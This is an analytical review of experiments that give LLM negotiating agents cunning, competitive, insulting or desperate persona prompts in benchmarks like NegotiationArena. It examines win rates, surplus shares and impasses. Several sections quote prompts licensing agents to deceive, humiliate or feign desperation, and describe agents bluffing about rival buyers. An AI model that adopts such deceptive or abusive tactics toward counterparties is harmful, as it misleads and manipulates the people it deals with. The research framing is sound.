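# Aggressive and greedy persona prompts in language model negotiation benchmarks

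## What a persona prompt changes and how bargaining is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also act as agents that haggle on behalf of a person or a firm. Researchers study this by having two agents exchange messages and offers for a few turns in an invented sale, then recording the price. In some experiments, they also give one agent a persona prompt, a line or two of added instructions telling it to be greedy, insulting, cunning, warm or desperate, and leave the rest of the game unchanged. The effect of the persona is the difference between this agent and the default agent, which is the same model playing the same game without the persona prompt.

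Some of these experiments found that harsh or cunning agents win more games. But an agent can win more games and still earn less, because hard bargaining also wrecks deals. It can also do well against one opponent and get nothing from another. So the same four questions apply to every experiment of this kind:

1. Did the agent earn more than the default agent over all its negotiations, including the failed ones?
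2. How often did talks end without a deal?
3. What sort of opponent did it face, and did that opponent give way easily?
4. Did the persona change the prices the agent offered, or just the language around them?

### How a test runs

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had a seller and a buyer bargain over a single object on their platform, NegotiationArena. The seller knows the object cost 40 to make, the buyer knows it will pay at most 60, and neither knows the other's number. Each of these private limits is a reservation price, the worst price a side can accept without ending up worse off. The seller names a price, the buyer accepts or makes a counter-offer, and they alternate for up to ten turns. If they agree, the game ends and the object sells at the agreed price. If they never agree, the negotiation is an impasse, and each side gets a fallback value,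 which is zero in most of these games.

In each turn, an agent usually writes private reasoning that the opponent never sees, then a message, then a formal offer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) went furthest in separating messages from offers in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, where agents use a different software command for each. In free conversation, a price might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and a researcher has to guess which. Separate commands remove that ambiguity and let researchers check whether a rude agent asks for more money.

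The persona goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Bianchi and colleagues put it on the last line, after the rules and the agent's goal, and gave it to only one player.

The default agent has instructions too, and they differ from study to study. In NegotiationArena, the default seller already has the goal of getting a high price. Bergemann and colleagues gave every agent a page of bargaining advice, including how to open aggressively and how to pace concessions, so adding "be tough" would have had less effect. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tried to remove character by describing each agent as a representative of its side and leaving out any mention of gender. A persona's effect is always relative to the default instructions, so two studies with different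 defaults can disagree without either being wrong.

### Goal, manner and licence to mislead

People who write persona prompts tend to mix three kinds of instruction.

A *goal* instruction sets what the agent should try to get, such as the highest possible score for itself. An agent can follow it while being perfectly polite. The exact wording matters. For an agent told to get a high score, a 10–10 split is much better than an impasse, but an agent told to beat its opponent has little reason to prefer the split, because both outcomes are ties.

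A *manner* instruction specifies how the agent should behave, such as by insulting, pleading, flattering or refusing to budge. An agent can follow some of these instructions through its messages alone. For example, it can insult a buyer and then offer the same price it would have offered otherwise. But it can refuse to budge only through its offers.

A *licence to mislead* permits the agent to fake, exaggerate or invent. The agent might falsely claim to have another buyer waiting, or overstate its costs. This can help the agent only if the opponent believes the claim, and in most of these games the opponent cannot check it.

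The cunning persona of Bianchi and colleagues combines a licence, a goal and a manner. In one game, the prompt describes the agent as "cunning and sly in your plan to get more than your opponent", which is the licence and the goal, and instructs it to humiliate and insult the other side, which is the manner. If that agent earns more, the experiment can't show which part caused the increase. Their desperate persona combines a manner (begging) with a pretence (the agent must fake its desperation).

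Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, divide these elements among more personas. Their selfish agent is defined mainly by its goal, their competitive agent by pressure and high opening demands, and their cunning agent by deception. The separation is still imperfect. In the sample game they print, the buyer's prompt describes a cutthroat negotiator who pushes aggressively, and it does not mention lying. Yet the buyer seems to have threatened to go to another seller, although the game has only two players. The seller has a desperate persona, and its prompt mistakenly gives it a buyer's goal, to lower the amount it has to *spend*, but the model bargained for a higher price anyway. Evidently a persona's label is a poor guide to what the agent will do compared with the transcripts.

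### Surplus, payoffs and the break-even deal rate

If a seller with reservation price *s* and a buyer with reservation price *b* agree on a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. These gains add up to *b* − *s*, the total gain available from a deal, which is called the surplus. For example, if *s* is 40 and *b* is 60, the surplus is 20. At a price of 55, the seller gains 15, or 75% of the surplus, and the buyer gains 5.

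The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Two different averages then describe what an agent earned. The payoff when a deal is made leaves out every impasse. The overall payoff includes them at their fallback value. If *d* is the deal rate, *g* the payoff when a deal is made and *f* the fallback value, then

overall payoff = *d* × *g* + (1 − *d*) × *f*.

With a fallback of zero this reduces to *d* × *g*, the form in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, use it.

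Now compare two sellers whose cost is 40, facing buyers whose limit is 60. The mild seller settles at 50 and closes 95% of its talks. It gains 10 per deal and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 overall. The tough seller holds out for 55 and gains 15 per deal. To do as well as the mild seller it needs 15*d* ≥ 9.5, so it must close at least 63% of its talks. This is its break-even deal rate, and it depends on how much the tough seller extracts:

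| Price the tough seller gets | Gain per deal | Deal rate needed to match 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 12 | 79% |
| 55 | 15 | 63% |
| 58 | 18 | 53% |
| 60 | 20 | 47.5% |

Raising the price from 50 to 55 is an increase of a tenth, but it raises the seller's gain by half, so the seller can lose a third of its deals and still earn as much in total. Even a seller that takes the entire surplus every time must close nearly half its talks to match that total.

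The buyers do badly long before the tough seller does. At the break-even point, the tough seller still earns 9.5, while the buyers' average falls from 9.5 to about 3.2. Some of their loss comes from the worse price, and the rest is surplus that nobody gets. A persona can therefore look harmless when only its owner's earnings are counted and still destroy a third of the total gain.

The fallback value shifts these figures. If the seller could gain 5 by selling elsewhere whenever talks fail, the mild seller would average 9.75, and the tough one would need a deal rate of only 47.5% to match it. A tough agent loses less from failed talks when it has an alternative, but most of the experiments don't provide one.

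Many experiments also report a win rate, the share of games in which an agent gets more than its opponent. This is easy to understand but can be very misleading. If the tough seller closes only half of its talks, all at 55, it earns an average of 7.5, less than the mild seller's 9.5. Yet its win rate is 100% if the researchers leave out ties and impasses, while the mild seller has no wins because it always settles at exactly 50. Bianchi and colleagues leave out ties when they compute win rates, though they also report average payoffs. Jeon and colleagues include ties, but they count both an impasse and a sale at exactly 50 as a "draw", even though the impasse earns both sides nothing and the sale earns each side 10.

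The same conflict between measures appears with real models. Zhang and colleagues ran thirteen models and a few simple scripts through the same set of simulated negotiations. Counting only the talks that ended in a deal, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini did better than a script that always conceded a tenth of the remaining distance to its reservation price. The model took 36% of the surplus on average, and the script took 31%. But the model closed only 52% of the talks in which a deal was possible, while the script closed 94.5%. So over all those talks, the script did better, taking 29% of the surplus to the model's 19%.

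The deal rate is misleading on its own. In the same tests, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, closing 99.9% of feasible talks, but took only 52% of the surplus, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and took 69%. Some talks should also fail. For 200 of the 600 items that Bergemann and colleagues included, the buyer's limit was below the seller's cost, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. A persona that makes an agent more willing to walk away could help it in those cases, but a test in which a good deal always exists would not show this benefit.

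Averaging the payoff only over completed deals creates a subtler problem. Tough agents lose some of their deals, probably not at random. The deals they still make will tend to be the ones with a large surplus or a pliable opponent, where any agent would have done well. So a persona can raise this average without getting a better price from any opponent.

### Soft and tough opponents

The break-even calculation treats the deal rate as a property of the seller, but whether a deal fails depends on both agents. Suppose every agent is either soft or tough and the surplus is again 20. Two soft agents split it and get 10 each. When a tough agent meets a soft one, the tough agent gets 15 and the soft one gets 5. Two tough agents never agree and get nothing.

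| | Against a soft opponent | Against a tough opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A soft agent gets | 10 | 5 |
| A tough agent gets | 15 | 0 |

Let *q* be the share of opponents that are soft. A tough agent earns 15*q* on average, and a soft agent earns 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 5*q*. The tough agent earns more only when 15*q* > 5 + 5*q*, which means that more than half of the opponents are soft (*q* > 1/2).

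Game theorists call this pattern hawk-dove, or chicken. An agent does best by taking the opposite style to its opponent's, so no single style is best against everyone. If agents keep switching to whichever style currently earns more, the population drifts towards an even split, where both styles earn 7.5. That is less than the 10 each agent would earn if all of them were soft.

The threshold of one half depends on the particular numbers. If the tough agent takes 10 + *x* from a soft one and leaves it 10 − *x*, the same algebra gives *q* > 1 − *x*/10. A greedier demand therefore needs *fewer* soft opponents to be worthwhile. An agent that takes 18 and leaves 2 does better than a soft agent when more than a fifth of its opponents are soft, because giving in to tough opponents now earns only 2. This assumes that soft opponents will still accept 2, which needs to be tested experimentally.

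The zero payoff for two tough agents also matters. Suppose two tough agents agree in some fraction *c* of their talks and split the surplus evenly when they do. They then average 10*c* each. Once *c* passes one half, this is more than the 5 that a soft agent gets from a tough one, so toughness is the better choice against either type. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because both agents choose to be tough and each ends up with less than 10. The rate at which two tough agents deadlock is therefore one of the more useful things to measure, which requires giving the persona to both sides.

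A related model is the Nash demand game, in which two players each name the amount they want. If the demands fit within the total, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. With 20 to divide, every pair of demands that adds up to 20, such as 10 and 10 or 15 and 5, is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its demand alone. Whether it is wise to demand 15 therefore depends on whether the opponent will settle for 5.

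*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) contrasts obstinate agents, whose demands ignore the opponent, with sophisticated agents, who adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. The soft agents in the table are adaptive, because they take 10 when they can and settle for 5 when they must. When everyone knows the size of the surplus, Ellingsen finds that evolution favors obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. A working paper of the same title (Ellingsen, 1995) describes the winning rule as accepting any share of one half or more and rejecting anything less. An agent that demands 15 gets nothing from opponents who follow this rule. In noisy settings, flexible behavior can survive, but flexibility encourages greedy demands, and some talks then break down. Bargaining with private reservation prices resembles the noisy case more closely,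 since neither side knows how much there is to divide.

A language model can be a soft opponent because it is naive, taking the other side's words and demands at face value and conceding to them. For example, a buyer whose last offer was 40 might always answer with the midpoint between that offer and the seller's latest price. This buyer offers 50 if the seller asks 60, and 55 if the seller asks 70. Against such a buyer, a higher asking price always gets a higher offer, up to the buyer's limit, so a persona that raises the asking price will look like a very effective strategy.

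Benchmarks differ in their choice of opponent. In self-play a model bargains against a copy of itself, and in cross-play against a different model. Plain self-play can reveal very little about toughness. Davidson and colleagues point out that when the only issue is a single price and results are averaged over both roles, the average payoff from a deal must be exactly half, so only the agreement rate is informative. Persona experiments often use a variant in which the same model plays both sides but only one side has the persona. This has the advantage of holding bargaining skill constant, but every opponent is the same model with the same habits, so the result covers only one column of the table above. Cross-play covers more columns, but it mixes the agent's skill with the quirks of whichever model it faces. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues replaced their language-model opponents with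 a simulator that follows fixed rules.

### Dividing a gain and enlarging it

Everything so far has been distributive bargaining, in which two sides divide a fixed gain, so more for one means less for the other. In integrative bargaining, the two sides negotiate over several issues and can increase the total gain by making trades between them. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with two people sharing a pizza. Alice is very hungry and cares mostly about the number of slices, while Bob loves a thick crust. If Bob gives up slices in return for crust, both end up happier than if they had split every issue evenly.

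Suppose all the slices are worth 8 points to Alice and 2 to Bob, and full control of the crust is worth 2 to Alice and 8 to Bob. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5. If Alice takes the slices and Bob controls the crust, each gets 8. If Alice is tough and insists on half the control of the crust as well as all the slices, she gets 9 and Bob gets 4. Her extra demand raises her score by 1 and lowers his by 4, so the total falls from 16 to 13 even though they reach a deal. When price is the only issue, toughness lowers the total only by preventing a deal. With several issues, it can also lower the total within a deal, and a researcher who looks only at deal rates and winners will miss that loss.

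### Changed offers or changed tone

If an insulting agent earns more than the default agent, it may have asked for more money, in which case the insults might not have affected the result. Or it may have asked for the same amount, and the opponent conceded more because of the language. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of the offers.

Bergemann and colleagues define a seller's initial aggressiveness as its first price divided by its reservation price, so a seller with a cost of 40 that opens at 80 scores 2. They define its concession rate as the fraction of the remaining gain that it gives up in one step, so a drop from 80 to 70 gives up 10 of the 40 above cost, or 25%. For buyers, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the first offer by the buyer's budget, and a low ratio marks an aggressive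 opening. Comparing these numbers with and without a persona prompt shows whether the prompt changed the agent's offers or only its tone.

An opening offer can pull the final price toward it, an effect called anchoring. In 100 games between copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.716 between the seller's first price and the final one. A persona could therefore succeed just by making the agent open higher, and a polite instruction to open high might work too. But the correlation probably overstates the effect of anchoring, because the seller's cost varied between 20 and 40, and a seller with a higher cost has reason to open and settle higher even if the first offer doesn't influence the buyer.

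The simulator of Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence that tone alone can affect the price. It fixes each price before a language model puts the move into words, so the wording never alters the offer. The wording shows the simulated bargainer's warm or pressing attitude in some versions and mutes it in others. All thirteen models took a smaller share of the surplus when the attitude showed, and the difference was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to warm language drawing out excessive concessions and pressing language making the models' play brittle. The losses ranged from about 1% to 6% of the surplus, which would be between 0.2 and 1.3 per negotiation in the 40–60 game. By comparison, the tough seller in the worked example gained 5 per deal by raising its price. Insults may have a stronger effect than the mild pressure in that simulator, but on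 these figures a persona that produces large gains has most likely changed the offers too.

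## An insulting, cunning GPT-4 in NegotiationArena

One experiment in the NegotiationArena paper made persona prompts in bargaining well known. Bianchi and colleagues told a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to be cunning and insulting. In one game, it won 82% of the time but earned about as much money as a GPT-4 with no persona. Most of the gap between its win rate and its earnings comes from talks that collapsed.

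### The three games

The sale of a single object, described above, is one of three games on the platform.

In Bianchi and colleagues' *multi-turn ultimatum game*, player 1 starts with $100 and proposes a split. The players can trade counter-offers for up to eight rounds, and either can accept the other's latest proposal. If they never agree, both get zero. The surplus is the whole $100, and neither player has a private reservation price. In the classic version from economics, player 2 can only accept or refuse player 1's proposal, and a refusal leaves both with nothing.

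In the *resource exchange game*, player 1 holds 25 units of X and 5 of Y, player 2 holds 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each aims to maximize its total resources. A player's payoff is the change in the number of units it holds, and an X counts the same as a Y. Trades leave the total at 60 units, so one player's gain is always the other's loss, even though the game looks like integrative bargaining because each side has plenty of what the other lacks. In the terms used here, the surplus is zero, and refusing every trade is better than losing on one. GPT-4 often missed this. It would offer 10 X for 3 Y, a net loss of 7 units, and say that it wanted to diversify.

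### The persona test

GPT-4 played both sides. Player 1 was always the default agent, and player 2 was cunning, desperate or default, so the persona agent always moved second. It was the player that starts with no money in the ultimatum game and the buyer in the sale, so the experiment had no insulting sellers. Bianchi and colleagues ran each pairing 80 times in each of the three games, for a total of 720 runs.

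The cunning prompt combines guile with insults ("Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them."), and no agent in the experiment was prompted with only one of the two.

The cunning agent's goal also changes from game to game. It plans to spend less in the sale and to get more resources in the exchange, but in the ultimatum game it plans to get more *than its opponent*. An agent with that goal has little reason to prefer an even split to an impasse. The desperate prompt for the same game sets only the goal of getting more dollars. If the cunning player fails to reach a deal more often than the desperate one, the cause could be its insults, its different goal, or both.

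### An 82% win rate and an average of 49

The default player 2 never won the ultimatum game. It got at most an even split, and its payoff averaged about $49, so nearly every game must have ended at or very close to 50–50. It could have received nothing in at most 2% of games.

The cunning player 2 won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was also about 49. Bianchi and colleagues explain that its payoffs fell into two clusters, good deals and zeros. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the players in the games with zero payoffs either failed to agree on a split or ran out of time. These games all count as ties, so the win rate excludes them.

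They don't give the number of impasses, but the formula for the overall payoff allows an estimate. In one game that they describe, the cunning player got $65. If its deals were worth 65 on average, the deal rate *d* must satisfy 65*d* = 49. That makes *d* about 75%, so about a quarter of the talks, or 20 of the 80, ended in impasse. The estimate depends on the assumed value of a deal:

| Average value of the cunning player's deals | Deal rate that gives 49 overall | Impasses |
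|---|---|---|
| $60 | 82% | 18% |
| $65 | 75% | 25% |
| $70 | 70% | 30% |

The true figure is probably toward the top of the table. The cunning player lost 18% of the games that had a winner, and those deals, worth less than 50 each, lower its average.

In the middle row, if no game ended in an even split, the cunning player won 49 of its 60 deals, which is 82% of the games with a winner but only 61% of all 80 games. Player 1 earned an average of $35 per deal and nothing in the 20 games without one, or about $26 per game overall, compared with about $50 against a default player 2. Together the two players earned about $75 of each $100, while two default agents earned nearly all of it. The persona therefore roughly halved the opponent's earnings but did not raise the cunning player's own.

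Eighty games are too few to rule out a modest gain or loss for the owner. If a quarter of the payoffs are zero and the rest are near $65, the average has a margin of error of about $6.

Bianchi and colleagues also write that the personas raised the average payoff and the win rate in all the games. But they describe the cunning player's payoff in the ultimatum game as very similar to the default's, so any rise there must have been slight. In the sale, the win rate can't have risen, because the default buyer already won every game.

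NegotiationArena's tournament between different models, which used no personas, shows a milder conflict between win rate and average gain. In the resource exchange game between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it did. But Claude 2.1 gained 2.45 units per game when moving second, while GPT-4 gained only 1.38.

### The other two games and the desperate persona

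Bianchi and colleagues published the persona results for the resource exchange and the sale as bar charts without printed values, so the gains can only be estimated. In the exchange, each player starts with 30 units and the payoff axis is marked from 0 to 3, so any gain from the personas was small.

The sale left buyers almost no room to improve. In the tournament, default GPT-4 buyers paid an average of 41 for an object that cost the seller 40, so they already took 19 of the 20 units of surplus. If they did about as well against a GPT-4 seller, a persona could add at most 1 more unit before the seller began to lose money. A test of whether toughness helps a buyer needs a default buyer that captures less of the surplus.

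There is stronger evidence that the desperate persona worked. Bianchi and colleagues report that agents pretending to be desperate improved their payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4. They don't name the game, but it is very unlikely to be the sale, because a 20% gain on 19 would require the seller to sell below cost. In the ultimatum game, a 20% gain would raise the average from 49 to about 59. If the desperate player's deals were worth about 65, like the cunning player's, it must have reached a deal in about 90% of its negotiations, compared with 75% for the cunning player.

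On those assumptions, begging also got the agent more than half. It won concessions as large as the insults did and lost far fewer deals. This could be because an agent that yields to a plea can describe itself as generous, while one that yields to an insult is rewarding abuse. The difference in goals could also explain it, since the cunning prompt told the agent to beat its opponent and the desperate prompt told it to get money.

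### An opponent that was easy to move

All these gains came from a single opponent, default GPT-4, and other results in the same paper suggest that it was a soft one.

GPT-4's opening offers in the ultimatum game were generous, clustering around $50, while those of Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 clustered around both $10 and $50. The persona agents therefore usually started with an offer of half the money and bargained up from there. When Claude 2.1 was player 1 against default GPT-4, it kept an average of $61, so GPT-4 got at most $39, compared with $49 against a copy of itself. The even split also depended partly on the stakes. When Bianchi and colleagues raised the sum to $10 billion, player 1 kept almost 79% of it.

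GPT-4 also tended to split the difference. In the sale, each new price tended to be close to the average of the previous two. Suppose that both players follow this rule exactly. The first player opens at *a*, the second replies with *b*, and every later price is the midpoint of the two before it. The prices then converge on

(*a* + 2*b*) / 3,

so the second player's opening counts twice as much as the first player's. If a seller asks 60 and the buyer replies with 45, the price heads for 50. If the buyer replies with 30, it heads for 40. In the ultimatum game, an offer of 50 followed by a demand for 70 leads to 60, then 65, then 62.5, and settles near 63. Real agents follow the rule only loosely, and a competent seller stops at its cost. But an extreme first reply is very effective against an opponent that bargains in roughly this way, and in this experiment the persona agent always made the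 first reply.

The correlation of 0.716 between opening and final prices fits this account, since the formula also gives the opening price some weight. But the sellers' differing costs probably explain part of the correlation.

GPT-4 behaved more strangely as a buyer that valued the object at about ten times its cost to the seller. Such a buyer should accept the first price or offer less, but in 41% of 100 trials GPT-4 replied with a *higher* price than the seller had asked for. Ordinary buyers did this in 11% of trials. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as necessary for a successful negotiation, even when the first offer was already a bargain. Telling the over-valuing buyer to be "self-interested" did not significantly change the rate. The much more vivid cunning prompt, by contrast, changed the results of the ultimatum game a great deal, but the two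 tests used different games and roles, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Default buyers even agreed to deals that harmed them. In one version of the sale, the object was worth 60 to the seller and 40 to the buyer, so there was no price both should accept, but the buyers still paid more than 40.

Bianchi and colleagues tested a three-turn ultimatum game in which player 2 makes the last proposal and player 1 must accept or reject it. GPT-4 refused more often as the share offered got smaller, although refusing meant getting nothing. In the classic two-turn game, it accepted almost any positive amount, but it may have remembered the textbook answer, since its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. The three-turn result likely explains the cunning player's impasses, because GPT-4 would concede to a moderate demand but sometimes refuse a large one.

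### Was it the insults?

The published transcripts suggest that the cunning prompt changed the agent's offers as well as its tone. When player 1 offered an even split, a default player 2 was inclined to accept because it considered the offer very generous and a much better one unlikely. A cunning player 2 mocked the same offer, demanded at least 70 and eventually got 65.

The buyers' transcripts differ in the same way. In its private reasoning, a cunning buyer planned to bid low and add an insult to fit its character, then opened at 10. A desperate buyer reasoned that a very low bid might offend the seller and end the talks, so it pleaded for a price of 45. Bianchi and colleagues chose these single examples to illustrate the personas and don't report average offers for each persona.

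In the ultimatum game, the most important change may have been that the cunning player turned down the first offer. In one tournament game that supports this, GPT-4 offered an even split to the weaker GPT-3.5, which misunderstood the rules and proposed that both players contribute $50, although it had no money. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and raised its offer to $60. GPT-3.5 then proposed another impossible trade, in which GPT-4 would provide $70 and GPT-3.5 would provide $30. GPT-4 corrected it again and offered $70, which GPT-3.5 eventually accepted. The polite but confused GPT-3.5 therefore got more from GPT-4 than the cunning agent did in the game with the $65 deal.

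Bianchi and colleagues didn't test a courteous player 2 instructed to decline an even split and ask for 70, so their results don't isolate the effect of the insults. Without that comparison, the simplest reading of the ultimatum results is that default GPT-4 accepted too early as player 2 and conceded too readily as player 1, and that almost any prompt that made player 2 hold out would have won it more games.

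### Reruns on newer models

Researchers have since repeated parts of this experiment, usually changing the prompts or the game as well as the models. *Mimicking Human Emotions* and the later seven-persona study by Jeon and colleagues both kept the sale game but tested a wider range of personas.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a Google Research study, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat of the cunning and desperate prompts. They added five prompts, which told the agent to be fully rational, to value fairness, to react emotionally, to play tit-for-tat (answering each move in kind), or to brainstorm several strategies and evaluate them itself. They paired all seven prompts with one another in the sale and reported results for buyers and sellers and for moving first and second. No prompt was consistently the best, and they describe the success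 of the cunning and desperate prompts as "highly opponent-dependent". Bianchi and colleagues couldn't have seen this because their persona agents met only one kind of opponent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no single strategy is best against every possible opponent in these games. For any strategy, there is some opponent against which it earns at most 1/*M* of what the best reply would earn, where *M* is the number of different messages the agent could send. Since *M* is extremely large, that share is close to zero. But such an opponent would presumably have to be very odd, such as one that concedes only when it receives one particular sentence. The results from pairing actual prompts are better evidence about ordinary bargaining.

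In another test, two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the sale 20 times in a row, with the earlier games available to read. For most pairs of prompts, the first agent earned about as much in the last five games as in the first five. An opponent that concedes to a persona once may therefore keep conceding, even when it can read the record of its losses.

Default opponents have changed more since 2024 than the persona prompts have. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reran all three NegotiationArena games without personas, using six models available in late 2025. In the 2024 persona experiment, default buyers had won every sale. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet bargained against itself in the rerun, the seller did better until the surplus reached about 50. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the seller did better until it reached about 65. The surplus in the original game is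 20, so these sellers now do better than buyers there. An insulting buyer would have more to gain than in 2024, but it would face a firmer seller.

In the ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83 as player 1 against OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini. An agent that faces a player 1 like this can't count on an opening offer of half the money.

It is less clear whether newer models are easier to anchor. Ríos and colleagues report correlations between opening and final prices of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both higher than GPT-4's 0.716. But they first converted each price into its position between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, which can produce a correlation without any anchoring. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and sells at 45, and the buyer's limit is 70. If the seller's cost is 20, the converted prices are 0.60 and 0.50. If the cost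 is 40, they are 0.33 and 0.17. Both converted prices fall even though the actual prices stay the same. The example is realistic, because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with very different costs often opened at 50.

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before replying, was less susceptible to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. If that holds generally, an extreme first bid will work less well against such models than it did against GPT-4.

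*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the emotional part of these personas. Its buyers received a short instruction of the form "You feel angry", with no encouragement to deceive or humiliate anyone. The buyers haggled over 20 items based on Craigslist listings, and the sellers had no emotional prompt. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both roles, in all nine pairings. Buyers whose emotions changed during the talks, in patterns found by an evolutionary search, saved more money and closed more deals than buyers with one fixed emotion or no emotional prompt. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) found that emotional prompts affected some models more than others, and that the models' baseline deal rates also differed.

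## Competitive, selfish and cunning personas compared with cooperative ones

In NegotiationArena, the cunning GPT-4 bargained only against a default GPT-4. Jeon and colleagues used the same sale, with a seller's cost of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60, but gave both sides personas, so a competitive seller might face an altruistic buyer or a cunning one. Tough personas took a larger share of the surplus in this experiment, and few negotiations failed. In several other two-party experiments, agents with similar personas almost never reached a deal.

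### Seven personas in one sale

Jeon and colleagues compared six personas with the default agent, which they call the control. They wrote three prompts for each persona to avoid relying on a single wording. Six models played both roles: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's chat model.

Seven personas and six models on each side give 1,764 possible pairings. The study has 1,737 rounds, so Jeon and colleagues apparently ran each pairing once and lost a few rounds. Each persona therefore faced nearly the same mix of opponents.

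These are the results for sellers, with the average price converted into the seller's share of the 20 units of surplus:

| Seller's persona | Rounds won | Average price | Seller's share | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 55.96 | 80% | 9 of 249 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.08 | 75% | 12 of 244 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.57 | 58% | 12 of 247 |
| Default | 33% | 47.54 | 38% | 22 of 249 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.50 | 38% | 13 of 247 |
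| Cooperative | 16% | 43.88 | 19% | 8 of 251 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.63 | 18% | 20 of 250 |

For buyers, a lower price is better:

| Buyer's persona | Rounds won | Average price | Buyer's share | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 63% | 46.38 | 68% | 9 of 249 |
| Desperate | 61% | 46.74 | 66% | 8 of 247 |
| Cunning | 62% | 47.04 | 65% | 6 of 245 |
| Selfish | 55% | 49.04 | 55% | 9 of 250 |
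| Default | 48% | 50.99 | 45% | 19 of 248 |
| Altruistic | 44% | 52.33 | 38% | 22 of 247 |
| Cooperative | 42% | 52.39 | 38% | 23 of 251 |

The competitive seller got 8.4 more per round than the default seller, which more than doubled its share of the surplus. The competitive buyer got 4.6 more per round than the default buyer. A cooperative persona reduced a seller's gain by 3.7 per round and a buyer's by 1.4. *Mimicking Human Emotions*, which tested the same seven personas on four OpenAI models, also found that the aggressive and self-centered ones did better.

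The selfish persona, which is mostly a goal, raised the seller's price by 4, while the competitive persona, which calls for pressure and high opening demands, raised it by 8. So telling an agent how to bargain seems to have helped more than telling it to be selfish. Permission to lie brought no visible extra gain. The cunning persona, which allows deception, did slightly worse than the competitive one in both roles, though the differences were small enough to be chance. This comparison is imperfect because at least one competitive buyer bluffed without such permission.

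The win rate is also misleading for the desperate seller, which won 44% of its rounds, compared with 33% for the default seller, but got the same average price. Desperate buyers did save about 4 per round. The seller's lack of gain might be due to an error in its prompt, which gave it a buyer's goal.

### Draws, impasses and sales at a loss

Default sellers drew 22 times and competitive sellers 9 times. A draw can be either an impasse or a sale at exactly 50, so these counts don't show that competitive sellers had fewer impasses. The default sellers' draws could all have been sales at 50, and the competitive sellers' draws could all have been impasses.

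There can't have been more impasses than draws. The study's average prices only add up if every draw was counted at a price of 50, so any impasse was counted as a gain of 10 for each side instead of zero. Even if all nine of the competitive sellers' draws were impasses, correcting for this would only lower their average gain from 16.0 to 15.6, which is still about twice the default sellers' 7.5. The competitive persona therefore raised the overall payoff in this game, not just the win rate.

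Two tough agents rarely deadlocked either. Competitive sellers met competitive, cunning or selfish buyers in about 107 rounds, and more than 90% of those rounds ended in a sale even if all nine draws were impasses between these agents. In the soft-and-tough model, toughness is the better strategy against either type of opponent once half of the talks between tough agents end in a sale. The rate here was far higher, so toughness destroyed very little of the surplus.

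However, the agents reached so many deals partly because they accepted terrible ones. As a seller, Gemini 1.5 Flash won 16 rounds, drew 16 and lost 262, at an average price of 40.07. Wins were at prices above 50 and draws count as 50, so its losing rounds must have averaged less than 39, which means it routinely sold the object for less than it cost.

Many buyers probably made the opposite mistake and paid more than their limit of 60. Competitive sellers won 162 rounds and lost 78. If their winning prices averaged 60 or less, their losing prices must have averaged at least 48, but the average for losing sellers across the whole study was 41. An opponent that kept to its limit would have walked away from the sales above 60, and the competitive seller would have earned nothing from them. So the 80% share of the surplus in the table is partly money that buyers lost on these deals.

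### Weak personas and weak models

Two of the seven opposing personas, the altruistic and the cooperative, were instructed to accommodate the other side. Jeon and colleagues report that competitive and cunning sellers got very high prices and win rates against these buyers. When altruistic or cooperative sellers met aggressive buyers, the price fell sharply. The averages in the tables include these easy opponents, so a tough persona would gain less in a market where nobody else had been told to be generous.

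GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash were weak sellers whatever their persona, winning only 38 of their 586 rounds. The buyers' overall advantage came entirely from rounds against these two models. Buyers won 53% of all rounds, which led Jeon and colleagues to conclude that the game slightly favors buyers, but when the other four models were selling, sellers won 59% of rounds and buyers 36%. Buyer personas also had little room to affect the win rate against the two weak sellers, since buyers of all kinds beat them 88% of the time.

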